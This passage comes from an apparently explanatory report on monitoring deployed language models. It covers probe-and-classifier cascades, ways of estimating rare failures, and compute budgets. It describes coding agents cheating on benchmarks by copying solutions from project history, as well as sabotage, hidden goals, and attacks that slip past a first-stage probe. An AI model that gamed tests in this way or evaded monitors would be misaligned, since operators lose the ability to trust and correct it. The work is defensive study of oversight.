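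That interval accounts only for sampling error. In a validation test, the screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept. If it also missed a tenth of these cases, the true rate would be about 0.053%, just outside the interval. If the behaviour had been as rare as bad calls on the example service, the sample would have contained one or two cases on average, with a 22% chance of none.

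The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A sample of coding sessions would therefore have been a poor guide to the whole service. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes a more extreme mismatch, involving a model that predicts which engineering designs will work. The model had an error rate of 4.8% across the general pool of designs, but none of the designs chosen with its help failed, so random audits of the pool would have wrongly suggested that it was unsafe to use.

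### Making a known failure more frequent

Developers who know which failure they are looking for can sometimes avoid collecting millions of samples, for example by using *importance sampling*. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, this method draws more inputs from the regions where the behaviour is likely. It then gives less weight to results it made more likely to appear, so that the estimate still applies to the original inputs.

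Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, change the model instead of the inputs. They compare the model before and after safety training and push its token probabilities in the direction that undoes the training:

$$\log p_\alpha(u)=\log p_{\text{before}}(u)+\alpha\left[\log p_{\text{before}}(u)-\log p_{\text{after}}(u)\right]-\log Z$$

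Here u is a possible next token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An α of −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the model before training, and higher values make the suppressed failure more frequent.

In the main example, a version of Qwen3-8B must write a comparison of two secret codes that takes the same time whatever the codes are. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak information. The trained model typically has no failures in 2,000 attempts, which shows only that its failure rate is below about 0.15%. At α = 4.5, it failed 124 times in 1,024 attempts. The researchers used the token probabilities in those 124 failures to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then used that slope to extrapolate back to α = −1. The same failures can also provide an importance-sampling estimate.

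In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000 using at most about 1,000 labelled outputs, whereas direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands. But it requires both versions of the model and a reliable automatic test for the failure. It also measures only how often the failure occurs on chosen prompts, so an operator would still have to find out how often users send prompts like those.

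To account for variation between prompts, Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a bad output for each prompt in a small test set, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method works because a prompt that produces a bad output once in 1,000 attempts still adds information, even though a single attempt would almost always look harmless.

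### Discovering a behaviour nobody has described

All these estimates require auditors to define the failure first. To discover a new kind of failure, auditors need a sample that includes unusual calls, even if it isn't representative.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method for finding actions that are more common in one group of AI agents than in others. A language model summarises each action without task-specific details, and the software places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights regions where one group has more actions than the rest, and a person reads a few examples from each region.

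On three coding benchmarks, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Benchmark | Guided by group differences | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (iQuest model) | 3 | 29 |

The cheating on Commit0 was a new discovery. Agents could copy the code they were supposed to write from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A text monitor might well have missed the cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on SWE-bench, it called the action routine until they gave it a report describing the problem.

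Cheating was common enough in these tests that even random sampling found a case within about 90 actions on average. Ten bad calls among 10 million might not form a visible cluster, particularly if they had little in common. The method also depends on groups behaving differently, so comparing them would reveal nothing if every version of a model misbehaved equally often on every kind of task.

### Stopping each instance

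An audit that finds a misbehaviour a week late is still useful, but an audit can prevent harm only if it flags the misbehaviour while the call is still running. Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window* that opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In their transcripts, the median window was ten messages long for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injections.

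Even if audits were instant, they could stop only the bad calls that were sampled. Auditing 3 million random calls a day gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad call, but on average it reaches only three of the day's ten. Auditing 37,000 flagged calls a day also reaches about three. To stop the others, an operator needs a check that runs on every call. Audits can still help prevent later attacks, because the operator can suspend the account responsible and use the bad calls found to train a better probe.

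## How do the tiers combine, and what can a fixed budget catch?

A check that runs on every call has to be cheap, but the cheap checks raise too many false alarms to refuse calls on their own. Operators get around this with a *cascade*, in which a cheap check screens all traffic and a costlier one examines only the calls that look suspicious. The average cost of checking a call is

$$\text{cost}=\text{first stage}+\text{escalation rate}\times\text{second stage}$$

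On the example service, an all-layer linear probe adds 0.0016% to the model's arithmetic and a 4-billion-parameter text monitor adds 43%. If the probe escalates 5.5% of calls to the monitor, the two together add 2.4%.

Bad calls are so rare that harmless traffic determines the escalation rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring rogue AI agents, includes a cascade whose first stage is a simple static guard instead of a probe. When the share of bad behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. An operator can therefore plan the cost of a cascade without knowing how common bad behaviour is.

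### One threshold or two

With one threshold, the first stage clears every call that scores below it and escalates the rest. With two, it clears calls below the lower threshold, flags calls above the upper one immediately, and escalates only those in between. Anthropic's production system uses one threshold, while Kramár and colleagues used two in their tests at Google.

The Google researchers choose the two thresholds by first sending every call to the text monitor. They then hand calls back to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per monitor call saved. An operator can also meet a budget that falls between two settings by switching between them at random. But an attacker could then resend a prompt until the more lenient setting was applied, so a fixed pair of thresholds is safer.

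The upper threshold matters less when bad calls are rare. Suppose the probe's scores follow the bell curves used earlier to estimate sampled audits, which give 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate. An upper threshold that refuses 1,000 harmless calls a day would also refuse about 29% of the bad ones. It would reduce the text monitor's 550,000 daily calls by only about 1,000. The operator would get faster refusals, but some would be mistakes the monitor could have prevented.

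### Why a pair can beat its stronger member

A text monitor that flags 0.3% of harmless calls raises 30,000 false alarms a day on the example service. In a cascade with one threshold, the monitor can raise a false alarm only on a call that the probe has escalated. If the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless calls and their errors are independent, 1,650 false alarms a day remain. The operator can then make the monitor more sensitive, and the extra bad calls it catches may outnumber those lost because the probe didn't escalate them.

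In practice, the two checks' mistakes overlap, since a legitimate security question can look like an attack to both. Still, some cascades in Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier let through fewer attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, and it took less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test set, which inflates the results a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

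The drawback is that the second stage never sees a call that the first stage clears. With one threshold, the cascade's recall is

$$r=r_1\times r_2$$

where $r_1$ is the first stage's recall and $r_2$ is the second stage's recall on the bad calls it receives. If the probe catches 60% of a certain kind of attack, even a perfect second stage can't raise the total above 60%. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the probe doesn't have to worry about the text classifier at all.

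Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. Google's results only partly support this. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe did worse than Flash on attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

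### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic built its cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both:

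$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the system refuses exchanges with a final score above zero, an exchange that scores +3 on the probe and −4 on the classifier goes through, because its final score is −0.15. The classifier can outweigh the probe, but only if its score is far enough from zero in the opposite direction.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment usually means a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

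The table compares it with the company's earlier systems, with compute shown relative to the oldest one. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight dangerous questions, it gets an answer that meets at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
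|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cascade formula explains most of the last saving. In the older cascade, the first stage was a text classifier about a third the size of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. With a first-stage probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

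Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% if the system runs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since the original classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would probably be higher on Sonnet 4.5, the model tested, because Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models.

The change in refusals depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop from the 0.38% it had published for its first system. In the table, the oldest system refuses only 0.073%, and the new system refuses more than the cascade it replaces.

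The security result is also less certain than it looks in the table. The attackers took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness. If the new system were as vulnerable as the previous cascade, there would be a 48% chance of finding no more than one weakness in 198,000 attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance would be about 12%. So the tests provide some evidence that the new system is more secure than the oldest one, but almost no evidence that it is more secure than the previous cascade. Even so, matching the previous cascade's security with an eighth of the compute would be a good result.

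### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues paired their selected Gemini probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text monitor from their other tests. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the confidence intervals overlapped for most settings they compared. They also chose the best setting using the test data, which may make that setting look slightly better than it is.

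On the paper's weighted error measure, the probe scores 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. If the probe passed a random 8% of calls to Flash, the cascade's error would be about 2.59%, between the two. The cascade can do better than both the probe and Flash only because the probe defers its low-confidence calls and keeps those it is more likely to get right. Sending Flash more calls than the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's on calls where the probe was more accurate.

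For this setting, the share of calls sent to Flash is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. If those calls were of average length, the cascade formula implies that the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone at 8%, and about a thirty-third as much at 3%. The figure of one-fiftieth could still be right if the deferred calls were shorter than average, which is possible in a test set that includes prompts of 900,000 tokens.

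A more expensive monitor isn't necessarily a better second stage after a probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash in that role at every budget, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

### Better routing and adjustable probes

A probe's uncertainty is only a rough guide to which calls to escalate to a second, more expensive check. Escalating a call that is ambiguous to both checks uses compute without improving the verdict. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second small probe to predict how much the expensive check would improve on the first probe's score, and escalates the calls with the largest predicted benefit. On four safety datasets, this method did better than routing by uncertainty over much of the range of budgets. It also found calls worth escalating in groups where the expensive check was worse than the probe on average.

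Some researchers use a more complex probe as the second stage instead of a text monitor. *D²-Monitor* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. It counts the steps at which a simple probe's score is close to the decision threshold and sends the passage to a larger probe if there are too many. The larger probe reads only the span of steps in which the scores were close to the threshold.

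Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, put the whole cascade inside one probe. Their *truncated polynomial classifier* begins with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that respond to combinations of activation values:

$$P_n(z)=w_0+w^{\top}z+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r^{(k)}\left(u_r^{(k)\top}z\right)^k$$

Here z is the prompt's average activation vector at one layer, and the letters other than k and R are learned weights. The terms with k = 2 can respond when two values are high together, which a weighted sum can't do. The terms with k = 3 can respond to three values together, and so on up to k = 5. R controls how many patterns the model can learn for each k, and the researchers set it to 64.

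The classifier computes the linear part first and converts the score to a probability of harm. With a cut-off of 0.1, for example, it stops if the probability is below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise adds the next term and checks again. The researchers trained the terms one at a time and froze the earlier ones, so that stopping early would still give a usable classifier. Standard training, which fits the whole polynomial at once, didn't reliably produce classifiers that could be stopped early.

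They tested it on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Using all five levels raised F1 from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B and from 86.7 to 88.1 on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but made almost no difference on a Qwen3 model. Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full classifier while using only slightly more weights than a linear probe.

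That saving is too small to matter on the example service. Evaluating all five levels takes about 1.8 million FLOPs per call, or a hundred-thousandth of a percent of the model's arithmetic, so the operator could compute every term on every call. Accuracy is a better reason to use the classifier, particularly if it leads to fewer escalations. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations not used in training, it flagged 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe. However, the definitions of harm differ between the two datasets, and an 8% rate would still send 800,000 harmless calls a day to the next stage.

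### What developers run on live traffic

The second stage in both Anthropic's and Google's cascades is a language model that reads text. Neither cascade uses an SAE or a circuit audit. Google runs its probes on live Gemini traffic, but its paper presents the cascade with Flash as an experiment and doesn't say that Google has deployed it.

OpenAI gives fewer details. *Path to Astra* describes activation classifiers as one part of a defence that also includes trained refusals, other classifiers and offline detection. In August 2026, OpenAI described new monitoring for its own model development as "multistage, starting with activation classifiers". It presented this as an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, so at least one later stage probably reads text.

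These 2026 accounts don't mention SAEs or circuit audits on live traffic. But they aren't complete lists of each company's safeguards, and "activation classifier" could mean a probe on SAE features or on raw activations. Among the published cases discussed so far, Rakuten's filter for personal data is the only SAE check in production, and it doesn't look for misbehaviour.

Some monitoring happens after the call. According to the trade outlet Blockchain News, OpenAI's text monitor for its internal coding agents reviews their work within 30 minutes of completion and covers more than 99.9% of traffic. Such a review can help prevent a problem from recurring, but it can't stop the first occurrence.

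### A budget for the example service

Suppose the operator of the example service can spend 3% more compute and 100 hours of staff time a day. If the operator copies Anthropic's rates, a probe escalates 550,000 of the 10 million calls to the second stage, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor, which refuses 5,000 of them, or just under 1%.

The table shows one way to spend the budget. The processing times assume one Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed.

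| Calls examined each day | Check | Added compute | Staff time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | All-layer linear probe | 0.0016% | None | At most about 0.15 seconds on a 500-token reply |
| 550,000 escalated | Text monitor | 2.4% | None | About 16 milliseconds of processing, plus any queue |
| 5,000 refused | Replay with SAEs on all layers, then a one-minute review | 0.06% | 83 hours | Minutes to hours, after the refusal |
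| 50,000 random cleared calls | Text monitor with broader instructions, then a review of flagged calls | 0.2% | 2.5 hours | Minutes to hours, after the reply |
| 4 chosen by reviewers | Circuit audit of one token, limited to 5,000 features | 0.2% | 12 hours | At least three hours |

This comes to about 2.9% more compute and 98 hours of work. The text monitor uses most of the compute, and reviewing refused calls uses most of the staff time. Reviewing only some refusals would save staff time, but the operator would find fewer of its mistakes and fewer accounts to suspend.

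The delay on escalated calls depends on whether the monitor checks the prompt or the response. A small monitor can check the prompt while the main model runs, and may finish before the first token appears. When the monitor checks the response, the server has to hold back text while the monitor reads it, possibly several times during a long reply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a separate classifier adds at least one forward pass of delay at this stage, while a probe can run as the model writes.

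The SAE could replace the text monitor in the second row, but replaying 550,000 calls and encoding all 42 layers would add about 7% to the service's compute, more than twice the budget. The evidence on accuracy also gives little reason to do it. Doing the same work on only the 5,000 refused calls would fit the budget and may help reviewers see why the probe fired.

Circuit audits don't fit at either level. Auditing all 5,000 refused calls, even with the limited graphs, would take two and a half times as much compute as serving the day's traffic, and 15,000 hours of staff time. Four audits a day are enough to investigate a few puzzling cases but not to screen traffic.

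Monitoring agents would also need a larger budget. Pramod and colleagues calculate a text monitor's cost from the tokens it reads and writes at every step, and most of their monitors averaged five scores for each judgement. Checking an escalated conversation with an agent could easily take many times as much compute as the 1,000-token calls assumed here.

### What happens to the ten bad calls

Four of the example service's ten daily bad calls are requests for help with cyberattacks. Suppose the operator has trained its probe on such requests and told the text monitor to look for them too. If the probe follows the bell curves, its recall is 94% when it escalates 5.5% of traffic. Assume the monitor recognises 90% of the cyberattack requests it receives.

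| Outcome | Bad calls a day |
|---|---|
| Cyber request blocked by the text monitor | 3.4 |
| Cyber request escalated, then cleared by the monitor | 0.4 |
| Cyber request cleared by the probe | 0.2 |
| Other misbehaviour that neither check looks for | 6 |

The cascade blocks 85% of the cyber requests but only 34% of all bad calls. The other six kinds of bad call, such as sabotage of a user's code, reach the text monitor only by accident, and the monitor's instructions don't cover them.

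The random sample of cleared calls is the only check in this budget for other misbehaviour, and it covers about one cleared call in 190. Even if the monitor's broader instructions let it recognise 90% of the bad calls it reads, it would find about one every five weeks, and fewer if the misbehaviour left little evidence in the text. So on an average day, the operator blocks three or four bad calls, finds none of the rest later, and never checks about six for the kind of misbehaviour they contain.

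### Escalation rate or first-stage recall?

Lowering the probe's threshold raises both its recall and its escalation rate. The next table shows the results at different thresholds, using the same bell curves and a text monitor that detects 90% of the attacks it receives.

| Escalation rate | Added compute | Probe's recall | Cyber requests blocked, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 53% | 1.9 |
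| 1% | 0.4% | 80% | 2.9 |
| 5.5% | 2.4% | 94% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 97% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 10.8% | 99% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 43% | 100% | 3.6 |

The operator gains very little by escalating more than a few percent of calls. Raising the escalation rate from 0.1% to 1% blocks one more attack a day and uses about 0.4% more compute, while raising it from 5.5% to 100% blocks one more attack every five days and uses about 41% more compute.

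If the probe were weaker, with the average scores of harmless and bad calls two standard deviations apart instead of 3.17, its recall at 5.5% escalation would fall from 94% to 66%, and the cascade would block 2.4 attacks a day. To get back to 94%, the probe would have to escalate a third of all traffic, which would raise the added compute to about 14%. Improving the probe therefore matters more than adjusting its escalation rate, especially for kinds of attack it currently detects poorly.

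The largest gain, though, would come from covering more kinds of misbehaviour. Ten probes take almost no more compute than one, but each sends its own false alarms to the text monitor. If each of the ten escalated a different random 5.5% of harmless calls, 43% of traffic would reach the monitor. The operator could instead set stricter thresholds, so that each probe escalates 0.55% of harmless calls and all ten together escalate about 5.4%. On the same bell curves, each probe would catch about 73% of its own kind of misbehaviour.

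If those ten kinds covered all of the day's bad calls, and the text monitor recognised 90% of those it received, the cascade would block about 6.6 of the ten bad calls instead of 3.4, for roughly the same compute. This assumes every new probe works as well as the one for cyberattacks. For fraud or other kinds of misuse, an operator could probably collect enough labelled examples to try training one. For sabotage or hidden goals, it would have to train the probe on misconduct it had deliberately produced, and it couldn't count on 73% recall in real cases.
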